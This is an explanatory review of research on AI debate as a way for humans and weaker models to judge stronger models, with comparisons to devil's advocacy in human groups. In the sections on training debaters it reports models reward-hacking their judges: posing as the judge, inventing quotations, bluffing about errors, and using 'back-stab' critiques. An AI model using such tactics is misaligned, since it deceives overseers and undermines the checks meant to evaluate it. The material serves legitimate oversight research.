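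In a 2026 test, Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected people's judgements but not those of weaker models.

Engels and colleagues found that more capable judges did better, but Elasky and colleagues saw no change in debate scores when they used a much larger judge. The way sides were chosen may explain the difference. When a critic chooses its own side, a judge of any ability can score as well as the critic by agreeing with it. In the debates that Engels and colleagues ran, both answers had an assigned defender, so the judge had no single stance to follow and had to rely on its own ability.

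## How judges' prior beliefs and biases affect the verdict

Judges rarely start a debate undecided. If the board member in the ledger example has already heard a rumour that the accountant pads his bills, she may dismiss the two invoices that a colleague without this suspicion would accept. To study this, researchers ask judges for an answer before and after the debate, which lets them count how many change from a wrong answer to a right one and how many from right to wrong.

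### Little-known science

In 2026 Carro and colleagues did this with ten scientific and technical topics, including mirror life, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. About half started with the false belief. Participants then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence. For one pair, they chose whether the United States in the 1970s had banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market, or had paid for exploratory research and given up.

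Some participants then read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned a side, while others questioned a single adviser whose side was chosen at random. The debater assigned the false statement also had to defend the false general belief. In the debate about supersonic flight, it argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Its opponent pointed to Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. Participants had agreed not to look anything up, so they had to decide which account of history to believe.

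Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Nineteen of them switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people who questioned a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be chance. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than after a debate.

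This group's final score of 57.6 percent isn't clearly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, because with 92 people the margin of error is about ten points either way. The group also started unusually low. Every other group began with about half its answers right, so part of the rise may be a return to normal.

Two more groups read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Accuracy across all three groups, 324 people in total, rose from 48 to 59 percent. The gain is smaller, but 59 percent from that many people is clearly better than chance.

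People with the false general belief gained the most but still did badly. In the group of 92, the share who chose the true specific statement rose from 20 to 44 percent among people with the false general belief, and from 62 to 70 percent among those with the true one. Neither change was significant on its own, and people who start out wrong have more room to improve.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to another question. After a debate about flight policy, for example, they might ask about an accident in 2000 instead. Of the 89 people in this group, 58 percent answered the new question correctly, about the same as after an ordinary debate but not significantly above chance.

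### Disputed claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* is the main test of debate on a subject that people already argue about. The researchers recruited as judges 34 Americans with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges rated specific claims as true or false before and after either following a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or questioning a single copy assigned a random side.

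| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| All | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about 7 points from debate. The researchers nevertheless conclude that debate helped mainstream judges most, because it beat consultancy by 15 points for them and by only 5 points, which was not significant, for the sceptics. These margins differ because consultancy misled the mainstream judges and helped the sceptics a little.

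The sceptics were also almost as accurate as the others before they heard any argument. Some of the claims, such as one that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus, had little to do with what divided the two groups. The results suggest that debate works about equally well for people with different outlooks, but they are weaker evidence that it can correct a false belief someone is attached to.

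The comparison with consultancy is also confounded. The debates took place after the consultancies, and the researchers invited back only 51 of the 68 judges, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully the first time. Practice and selection may both have raised the scores after debate.

The researchers also tested climate claims, but only with model judges. On both subjects, a lone adviser with the right answer made the models much more accurate, and one with the wrong answer made them much less accurate. Debate had smaller effects in both directions.

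### Judges corrected and judges unsettled

The published counts from both studies show how often each procedure changed the minds of judges who were initially wrong and those who were initially right.

| Judges and procedure | Wrong judges corrected | Right judges unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Little-known science, lone adviser | 41% | 44% |
| Little-known science, debate | 35% | 16% |
| COVID-19 (mainstream judges), lone adviser | 42% | 36% |
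| COVID-19 (mainstream judges), debate | 43% | 13% |

Debate corrected no more of the mistaken judges than a lone adviser did, but it led far fewer of the correct judges to give up their answer. This makes sense because a lone adviser assigned a random side argues against the right answer half the time, with no opponent to respond. In the COVID-19 study, judges who began with the right answer kept it only 49 percent of the time when a lone adviser defended the wrong one.

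When the same adviser happened to defend the right answer, judges who began with the wrong one switched 75 percent of the time. At these rates, an adviser who was always right would leave about 84 percent of the judges with the right answer, and one who was always wrong would leave about 38 percent. An adviser free to choose its side would therefore need to be right about 70 percent of the time to match the debates, assuming judges trusted it as much as they trusted one assigned a random side.

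A change of mind after a debate is a fairly good sign that the new answer is right. Of the 324 people in the science experiments, 83 switched their answer, and 70 percent of those ended up right, compared with 55 percent of those who kept their first answer. After consultancy, 47 percent of those who switched were right, so switching was not a sign of a correct answer.

### Model judges with a belief in the prompt

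The five proprietary models that Carro and colleagues used as judges chose the correct scientific statement between 85 and 93 percent of the time before reading a debate. So to get judges who started out wrong, the researchers wrote either the true or the false general belief into the prompt. They told each model to answer from that perspective, but to revise its view if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. The table shows accuracy before and after a debate for four of the models.

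| Judge | No belief added | False belief added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 17% → 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 13% → 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 4% → 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 6% → 8% |

Without an added belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 narrowly missed significance. With an added belief, debate tended to push Claude further towards the belief in its prompt. The effect was clearest when the final question was about a related statement the debate hadn't covered. Claude's accuracy then fell from 15 to 6 percent with a false belief and rose from 89 to 96 percent with a true one. A lone adviser instead weakened both beliefs.

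One explanation is that a debate always contains some support for each side, so a judge who wants to keep a belief can find a reason to. But the models may have been following their instructions, which were both to keep a perspective and to be ready to drop it. A model that gives more weight to the first instruction will stay wrong however good the arguments are. This experiment can't show which explanation is right.

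Debate can also make small open models less accurate judges, even with no added belief. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72 percent before the debates to 48 percent after them, about what it would get by guessing.

### Panels of judges

Courts often use several jurors, partly so that one person's prejudice doesn't decide the case. To test whether using several judges would help in debates, Carro and colleagues took individual judges' answers and afterwards sorted them into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent. After the debate, weighting added only two correct groups out of 72, so there is little evidence that it helps.

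Much of the benefit of voting is arithmetic. If three judges make their mistakes independently and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$p^2(3-2p).$$

For $p = 0.59$, the accuracy of the 324 individuals, this is 63 percent, close to what the groups achieved. If $p$ is below one half, which can happen when the judges share a false belief, a vote makes the result worse. In groups where most members started with the false general belief, the weighted vote after the debate was right 44 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent in the other groups.

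Discussing the debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Carro and colleagues had 127 people discuss it in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Another 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models, and their accuracy rose from 54 to 57 percent, which was not significant.

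Discussion sometimes made model judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. When they didn't have to agree, a judge in the minority gave up the right answer 26 percent of the time if it held the true belief, and switched to the right answer 18 percent of the time if it held the false one. In panels of seven judges drawn from several models, accuracy rose from 58 to 64 percent during discussion. Carro and colleagues had also given those judges different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

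An organiser with three human judges should therefore collect their verdicts privately and count them. The organiser can also consider how confident each judge is. Among people who answered on their own after a debate, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right 75 percent of the time, but they were little more than a quarter of the group.

### Rhetoric aimed at known biases

A judge with no opinion on the question may still favour a certain kind of speech. Liu and colleagues tested this in an experiment with detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick that exploited one of four known biases: giving too much weight to the first information received, preferring longer arguments, being impressed by technical language, and overlooking bad logic. The side using the trick was truthful in half of these debates and mistaken in the other half, so the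 researchers could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of the truth.

On average, the rhetoric shifted judgements 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A debater who would otherwise win half the time would win about 59 percent of debates if only they used it. All four kinds of rhetoric shifted judgements in this direction, by 7 to 11 points, but none of the individual effects was statistically significant.

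The design made an effect easier to find in two ways. Liu and colleagues kept only speeches that had swung at least one of six model judges, so the speeches were not typical of the style. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out what the other side was doing, though an opponent trying to win would have every reason to.

Some evidence suggests that pointing out the rhetoric would help. The 88 readers (30 percent) who correctly identified which side had used it chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others. The readers who identified it may have been more careful to begin with, so the comparison doesn't prove that a warning would have the same effect on everyone else.

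Participants who cited physical evidence for their decision were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who gave other reasons. This is also only a correlation, but asking judges to name the evidence behind their verdict would take little effort.

### Debate in automated fact-checking

Fact-checking is an obvious use for debate. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) compared debate with a single model reading the same evidence, using 300 real claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined.

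In their procedure, an advocate quotes passages that support or refute the claim, and a challenger looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes, without knowing who offered it or what it was meant to prove. A program works out the verdict from the quotations that pass the audit, and abstains if none do. The challenger never sees the advocate's case, so the two sides oppose each other without exchanging arguments. The table shows the results with the same small model in every role.

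| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One judge | 186 |
| Majority of five readings by the same judge | 196 |
| Advocate, challenger and auditor | 164 |
| One judge, overruled whenever the auditor's procedure reached a verdict | 195 |

The three-role procedure did worst because it abstained on 132 claims, and the single judge had been right about 63 of those. The verdicts it did reach were right 78 percent of the time, slightly more often than the single judge's firm verdicts. Using the procedure only to overrule the judge gave nine more correct verdicts than the judge alone, but asking the judge five times worked equally well for a similar cost.

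Pavlíček and colleagues also tried different models in different roles and found that changing the auditor affected the outcome, while changing the models that argued made almost no difference. The choice of judge therefore seems to matter more than the choice of debaters when they all have the same evidence.

*MAD-Fact* (2025) reports that a debate system outperformed other automated fact-checkers. But the system worked best when its models could also search for evidence, so its lead may come more from the searching than from the debate.

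Pavlíček and colleagues mention a third system, DebateCV, in which two debaters argue opposite sides before a moderator. Its developers found that an untrained moderator tended to give neutral verdicts even when the evidence was decisive, and they had to train it on artificial debates to correct this tendency.

### Making a settled question look open

People have the same problem when a discussion gives equal time to sides with unequal evidence, which critics of journalism call *false balance*. If a programme gives a climate scientist and a denier ten minutes each, viewers may conclude that scientists are evenly divided. Debate with assigned sides carries this risk by design because every claim gets an opponent, however strong the evidence for it.

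For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the researchers wanted both debaters to have sources to cite. Sources for the true version of each claim were plentiful, but for the false version the researchers often had to search unreliable websites or go far down the list of search results. The judges saw citations from both sides and could not tell how much harder one set had been to find.

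The rates at which debates correct and unsettle judges give an idea of when this becomes harmful. Let $a$ be the share of judges who are right before the debate, $c$ the share of wrong judges that it corrects and $u$ the share of right judges that it unsettles. Afterwards, accuracy is

$$a(1-u) + (1-a)\,c,$$

which is lower than $a$ whenever

$$a > \frac{c}{c+u}.$$

For the 324 people in the science experiments, $c$ was 0.35 and $u$ was 0.16, which puts the limit at 69 percent. The limit for the mainstream judges of COVID-19 claims was 76 percent. If the share of judges who were right at the start had been above these limits, and the rates had stayed the same, the debates would have made the judges less accurate. With 95 percent right at the start, accuracy would have fallen to between 82 and 84 percent.

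The rates probably wouldn't stay the same. When nearly everybody has the right answer, they often have good reasons for it, and the case against it is often weak. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash began with high accuracy and did better after debates, though Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma did worse. None of these experiments tested a settled question on a group in which nearly everyone knew the answer, so we don't know how large the danger is.

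The closest evidence comes from the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which people questioned a model that they knew was usually right. Half of them first read an argument for each answer. Among those who did not read these arguments first, the average shift towards the model's answer would take someone from 50 percent confidence in that answer to 83 percent. Among those who did, it would take someone from 50 percent to 74 percent.

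This extra doubt helped these participants do better on the questions the model got wrong. But the model was right 75 percent of the time, so on average 74 percent was about the right amount of trust, and doubting the correct answers was a mistake. Reading both arguments brought no significant gain in overall accuracy, and these participants gave less accurate probabilities than the other group. The arguments made people more cautious but didn't make it clear enough which answers to doubt.

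An organiser can reduce false balance by telling the judge that the rules require an opponent and how much evidence each side had to choose from. Telling the judge how often such claims are true is riskier. If a board member judging a company's accounts hears that 95 of every 100 sets are correct, she may stop listening to the bookkeeper whose role is to catch the incorrect ones. This is another reason for the organisers, rather than the judge, to account for how often such claims are true.

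## What the roles become when models are trained to win

Most of the experiments so far used debaters that were only prompted to argue, not trained to win. A trained debater has thousands of chances to learn what fools the judge, so it may end up playing its role very differently from how its instructions describe it.

### One model in both roles

Researchers train debaters by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes many responses, each gets a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the score was a weaker model's verdict.

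Each debate began with a competition mathematics problem. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, acting as proponent, reasoned in private and then wrote a solution. The same model, given a different prompt, acted as opponent and wrote a critique. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six of the eight votes went to the proponent, its reward was 0.75 and the opponent's was 0.25.

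To find out which responses scored higher, the training program picked one turn at random and had the model write several versions of it. For example, it might collect several critiques of the same solution and reinforce those that reduced the proponent's votes the most. Training on both roles updated the same model, while the judge stayed fixed.

The correct answers did not affect these rewards. Kenton and colleagues used them only to check whether the proponent was getting better at mathematics or just at winning votes. They explain in a blog post that after training they would keep only the proponent's first answer and throw away the rest of the debate.

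### Training without an opponent

Under reward hacking, the judge's approval stops tracking the truth. Kenton and colleagues therefore measured it by a fall in the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. If the judge accepts $a$ right solutions and rejects $b$, and accepts $c$ wrong solutions and rejects $d$, then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

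The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one who guesses. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.58. If the judge later accepts 74 right solutions and 22 wrong ones, its approval rate rises from 80 to 96 percent, but the MCC drops to 0.24.

This is the pattern behind the earlier result, in which accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The proponent, trained alone, had learned to add remarks in which it posed as the judge or a critic, as if someone had already checked the solution. About 90 percent of its answers included such remarks by 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

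Zhou found a starker case in school mathematics. Zhou rewarded a model for giving answers that it then approved itself. Its approval rate rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share of answers that were right stayed at about 20 percent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, approval stayed level and accuracy rose by three points, so the judge's reward had caused the inflation. A panel of three models from different companies still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. Zhou had deliberately kept the model from reasoning at length, which lowered its accuracy. With normal reasoning, 84 percent of its answers were right before training, and the gap between approval and accuracy after training was under nine points.

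Kenton and colleagues also tried two remedies that did not use an opponent. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking. Making the proponent write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, which then declined faster.

### What the opponent added

With an opponent, the judge's MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near a slightly higher peak instead of falling.

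| What the training rewarded | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict, with no opponent | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| Matching the correct answer | 77.3% |

Training on correct answers shows roughly how well the model could have done with a perfect judge. The opponent closed

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

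of the distance. That percentage is less certain than it looks, because it depends on a single run with correct answers. If that run had peaked one point higher, the figure would be 37 percent, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57 percent.

Kenton and colleagues think the steadiness matters more than the two extra points. On a task with no answer key, nobody can see when accuracy peaks and training should stop. But some of the steadiness may come from slower learning. They cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of the training went into solutions, so the proponent also had less chance to learn to fool the judge.

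The proponent's behaviour is better evidence that the opponent mattered. Late in training, the proponent had stopped posing as the judge, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

### Told to confirm, rewarded for attacking

The opponent's usual prompt described it as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. Early in training, the opponent often did so. By the end, it rarely conceded and behaved just like an opponent prompted to give the strongest evidence against the solution.

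The payoff explains why. If all eight votes would go to a correct solution, an opponent that confirms it earns nothing. One that quibbles about whether the problem meant real or complex numbers, and changes one vote, earns 0.125. Kenton and colleagues describe their debates as having no assigned sides, but the reward still pushed the opponent to disagree. Organisers who want an opponent that is free to agree have to reward it for agreeing correctly, because training will override an instruction that it may agree.

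This form of forced opposition also requires more arguments for false conclusions than assigning sides by lot, which makes a debater defend the wrong answer half the time. If 75 percent of the proponent's answers are right, an opponent that always attacks argues for a false conclusion in three debates out of four. As the proponent improves, the opponent has fewer real errors to practise on.

The opponent learned some useful habits too. It pointed out the proponent's skipped steps and unjustified claims, and the judge found these objections convincing. But it also used bold type and capitals, and told the judge that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

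Kenton and colleagues report that the proponent's accuracy collapsed in the preliminary runs described earlier, where the opponent had no word limit and won nearly every debate. They prevented this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a growing penalty for going over. They did not limit the private reasoning. With the 150-word limit, the opponent became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the proponent's accuracy stayed stable.

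A short limit also keeps an opponent from explaining a subtle mistake properly. In the ledger example, 50 words are enough to report that a roofer's bill appears twice, but probably not to explain that the company has valued its stock by the wrong method. Kenton and colleagues expect that players trained to debate will end up hacking the judge unless something restrains them, and they would like a restraint with fewer drawbacks.

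### Knowing the truth and getting it across

One possible fix is to reward the opponent for the truth instead of for attacking. Kenton and colleagues tested this by training only the opponent, using the correct answers. In one version, they rewarded it for saying correctly whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, they rewarded it only when it convinced the fixed judge of the correct verdict, and its reward rose slowly.

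The opponent could evidently tell right solutions from wrong ones but struggled to convey this. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too stubborn, or its votes too noisy to learn from. The rules may also have made the task harder, because the verdict depended only on the final answer. A solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so showing that one step was faulty didn't prove the answer wrong. The judge might still have to work out the answer for itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

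Letting the proponent reply helped when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. The opponent then began to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the proponent had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. The real faults the opponent found were nearly always copying mistakes.

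Adding a rebuttal kept the judge's verdicts more reliable and made the proponent more accurate, almost matching the result with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations, but the judge went back to looking at the mathematics. With the stronger judge, a rebuttal did not help because there was less damage to repair.

### Better answers from worse verdicts

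*Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift*, by Wells and colleagues, describes a similar experiment in which the judge proved unreliable. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. In the longer version of the debate, the opponent spoke both second and last.

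The proponent's accuracy rose throughout training and ended between that of a model trained without an opponent and that of one trained on correct answers. But after about 50 steps of the longer version, the judge began rejecting more and more correct solutions. The opponent had learned to denounce every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotive terms, which Wells and colleagues call "spurious-critique". It had also learned to say in its first critique that the solution appeared correct and then condemn it in its final speech, when the proponent could no longer answer, which they call "back-stab".

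It may seem odd that a proponent can improve while its judge gets worse. But the proponent learns from the difference between what right and wrong solutions earn. If a share $m$ of its solutions is right, and the judge accepts a share $s$ of right solutions and rejects a share $t$ of wrong ones, its average reward is

$$m\,s + (1-m)(1-t),$$

which grows with $m$ at the rate $s+t-1$. This is Youden's $J$ again, and the proponent has a reason to be right as long as it is above zero.

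Suppose 80 percent of solutions are right. A judge swayed by harsh critiques accepts 30 percent of the right ones and 5 percent of the wrong ones. Only 43 percent of its verdicts are correct, but $J$ is 0.25, and a right solution is rewarded six times as often as a wrong one. A judge misled by the proponent's tricks accepts 99 percent of right solutions and 95 percent of wrong ones. About 80 percent of its verdicts are correct, but $J$ is only 0.04, so the proponent gains almost nothing by being right. A less accurate judge can therefore be more useful for training. If the opponent wins every debate, however, $J$ is zero and the proponent learns nothing about mathematics from the verdicts, which may be why accuracy collapsed when Kenton and colleagues set no word limit.

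Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to what the models could do before training. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions to them, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model that Kenton and colleagues trained still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models, harder problems and training that adjusts the whole model.

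The word limit may matter at least as much, because in their preliminary runs without it, the opponent also overpowered the judge. The two experiments also used different judges, and nobody has varied these features one at a time. In both experiments, though, the opponent learned to attack correct solutions, so the disagreement is about how much this harms the judge.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules that let the opponent always gain from attacking and give it the last word. They suggest penalizing the opponent heavily when the proponent can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides make their closing statements simultaneously. They also warn that each fix may only lead the opponent to a subtler trick. Their charts come from a single run of each arrangement, and the advantage over training without an opponent disappeared when Qwen itself was the judge.

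### Picking the best of many arguments

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) by generating many arguments and selecting those that scored best. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model scored every combination.

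If they draw $n$ solutions at random from a pool of $N$, allowing repeats, and keep the highest-scoring one, the solution ranked $k$ from the bottom is chosen with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With $N=50$ and $n=10$, the top solution comes out 18 percent of the time. A larger $n$ applies more pressure, and the researchers can set $n$ separately for each role.

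With no opponent, more selection made solutions to programming problems more convincing but less often correct. Adding an opponent that was "forbidden from conceding" removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Selecting the strongest critiques instead of using ordinary ones made almost no difference. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while searching for the most damaging critique added little in most settings.

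Arcadia Alignment's results suggest that an opponent needs only a prompt, whereas Kenton and colleagues found that an opponent that didn't learn alongside the proponent was no better than none. Both findings are tentative, because Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions in its main tests and couldn't rule out small effects, and Kenton and colleagues' result comes from preliminary runs.

Another difference is that training can produce a trick that works on every question, such as posing as the judge, while picking among 50 answers to one question can't. Kenton and colleagues found signs that skill at convincing a judge carries over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics does. An opponent may need to keep learning only once the proponent has started to find such tricks.

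One of the published examples shows that selection can reward a critique with a wrong calculation. A program used a formula for the average number of moves a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. One critique tested the formula on three points in a row, starting in the middle, where it gives 6 moves. The critique also calculated 6 as the correct answer, so it found no counterexample and left the judge 59 percent confident in the program. The winning critique used the same test but put the correct answer at 4, which brought the judge's confidence to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one move to reach an end and then four on average to reach the other. The judge was right to reject the program, but both critiques had miscalculated. The winning critique was more persuasive because its wrong answer differed from the program's.

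### Earlier training with assigned answers

The first two attempts at training debaters gave each debater an answer to defend, and that answer was wrong half the time. Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic reported the earlier attempt in 2023. Claude 2 wrote one argument for each of two answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read, and neither argument responded to the other. Training reinforced the argument that won and discouraged the other by the same amount.

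The debater soon found a formula that worked on the judge. When defending the wrong answer, it began by granting that the right one looked correct at first glance. Radhakrishnan dealt with this by training the judge at the same time, using correct answers, so that the judge could learn to associate the formula with wrong answers.

With training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent, while a judge who saw no arguments stayed at about 67 percent. Stronger debaters didn't clearly make any given judge more accurate, so the gain seems to have come from the judge's training. Training the judge also requires correct answers, at least on some similar task.

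Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed during debate training and found the four-point gain in judge accuracy described earlier. At each turn their model wrote two speeches for the same side, and training favoured the one that won more of the judge's confidence. The debater learned to quote almost twice as much of the story. A consultant trained without an opponent quoted 70 percent less, although that change was barely significant. In its second speech, 98 percent of the quotations were repeated from its first.

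Versions of the debater that did better with the judge used in training also did better with GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had learned quirks of the training judge.

The results of Arnesen and colleagues also bear on the handicap of arguing against one's own belief. Before the debates, they had the model choose which answer it would rather defend, and it chose the correct one 66 percent of the time. Judges were right in 82.5 percent of debates on the questions where the model chose correctly and 65.7 percent of debates on the rest. If the judges had simply detected the model's preference, they would have been wrong more often than right on the questions where it chose incorrectly. Judges' accuracy rose with the debaters' skill on both sets of questions, so practice at defending either answer hadn't erased the advantage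 of the true one.

### Practice in defending falsehoods

This training gives models practice in arguing for false claims, and some became good at it. They invented quotations, feigned agreement and phrased wrong answers to sound carefully considered. Supporters of debate reply that the opposing debater gets equal practice in exposing such arguments. The proponent that stopped posing as the judge is evidence for this, and so is the judge that became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive.

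The evidence that the benefit comes from exposure is weaker. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiments, the debaters improved mainly by presenting more evidence, and their rebuttals hardly affected the verdicts. With a weak judge, the opponent that Kenton and colleagues trained tended to bluff rather than check the mathematics. When they also prompted it to mislead that judge, training didn't correct its habit of inventing errors, and verdicts got worse. The proponent still became about as accurate as it did against an ordinary opponent.

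Kenton and colleagues instead reply that the opponent is allowed to lie. They compare it to a defence lawyer who makes the best case for a client whether or not the client is guilty. The opponent's job is to put pressure on the proponent's first answer, which is the only part of the debate anyone will use. The proponent's rising accuracy in both 2026 experiments supports this for mathematics.

But the lawyer and the author of the first answer are the same model. Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards partly because a model rewarded for cheating on one task may become more willing to cheat on others. The same reasoning applies to a model rewarded for bluffing as an opponent. They measured the model's accuracy at mathematics and left the effect of debate training on deception for later work. Training two separate models and discarding the opponent would avoid some of this risk but would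 double the memory needed.

Training without an opponent also taught deception. The proponent, which is the part that developers would keep, learned to pose as its own judge in nearly every answer.

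## Appointed devil's advocates in human groups

The members of a board, committee or jury usually argue with each other and then decide for themselves, without an outside judge, so an opponent can win only by changing the other members' minds. Even when everyone likes a plan, the chair may appoint a devil's advocate to argue against it.

A devil's advocate can do her job well without winning the argument, because the group can change its plan to meet her objections, whereas a debate judge has to choose between two debaters. The advocate usually has a vote too, and she may cast it for the plan she has just attacked.

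An appointed devil's advocate starts at a disadvantage if the others have already made up their minds. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who has studied dissent for years, told Ilaria Schlitz that a jury's final verdict matches the majority on its first ballot almost 90 percent of the time. The figure shows how rarely a minority prevails, but it doesn't measure pressure to conform, because many of those majorities were probably right.

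### Criticising a plan or writing another

*Difference and challenge in teams*, a free Open University course, describes two procedures. One is *devil's advocacy*, in which one person proposes a plan and a critic searches the plan and the analysis behind it for inconsistencies, errors and irrelevant material. The critic writes a report or confronts the proposer in front of the decision-makers. The decision-makers then accept the plan, change it or start again.

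Suppose the managers of a bakery chain want to put tables in all 20 of its shops. Their appointed devil's advocate points out that five shops are too small and that the budget leaves out the cost of extra toilets. The managers drop the five shops and correct the budget. The plan is now better, but they still don't know whether the money would be better spent on something else.

In *dialectical inquiry*, the opponents have to write a complete counter-plan. It takes more people and more steps:

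1. One group writes a plan and lists its main assumptions, such as that customers come in at lunchtime and want to sit down.
2. A second group looks for a plausible alternative to each assumption. Perhaps most customers buy bread on their way home. The group gathers data on this and builds a rival plan around it, such as opening stalls at railway stations.
3. Both groups present their plans to a review group that includes the senior manager, and each attacks the other's plan. A facilitator ends the debate when the arguments start to repeat.
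4. After a break, everyone works through the assumptions together. They discard the weak ones, reword others and devise simple tests for those still in dispute. The bakery could put tables in one shop for a month.
5. The whole group writes a new plan from the assumptions that it now accepts.

The course warns that devil's advocacy tends to emphasise the negative, and suggests that dialectical inquiry may be more balanced. But dialectical inquiry needs a counter-plan from people who will completely contradict their colleagues' plan. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, doubted that many companies could find such people.

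Experimenters usually run both procedures by splitting a small group in two. In Roberto's (2001) *Decision-Making Exercises (A), (B), and (C)*, one half proposes a plan and the other half criticises it, or each half develops its own plan and the halves debate them. The people who argued the opposing side then help make the decision.

### Better plans and less enthusiasm

In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared both procedures with *consensus*, in which members exchange ideas freely and seek a solution everyone can accept. The groups worked on a business case, and judges rated their assumptions and plans. Groups that used either procedure made better decisions than the consensus groups, but the consensus groups were more satisfied and more committed to their decisions.

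Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found the same pattern among fast-rising middle managers. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both produced better decisions than consensus, with no difference between the two. The managers who used them reported rethinking their own assumptions more, but accepted their group's decision less. With practice, groups using any of the three methods made better decisions in less time, and their members reacted more favourably.

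Lower acceptance is a problem because the members of a group often have to carry out its decision. But some loss of enthusiasm is reasonable, since a manager who has just heard what could go wrong with a plan should be less sure of it than one who has heard only praise.

The improvement in quality may come from making better use of what members already know. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with that of its own members. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than their average member, while consensus groups didn't. This is a weak comparison, though, because a group could beat its average member just by adopting its best member's plan.

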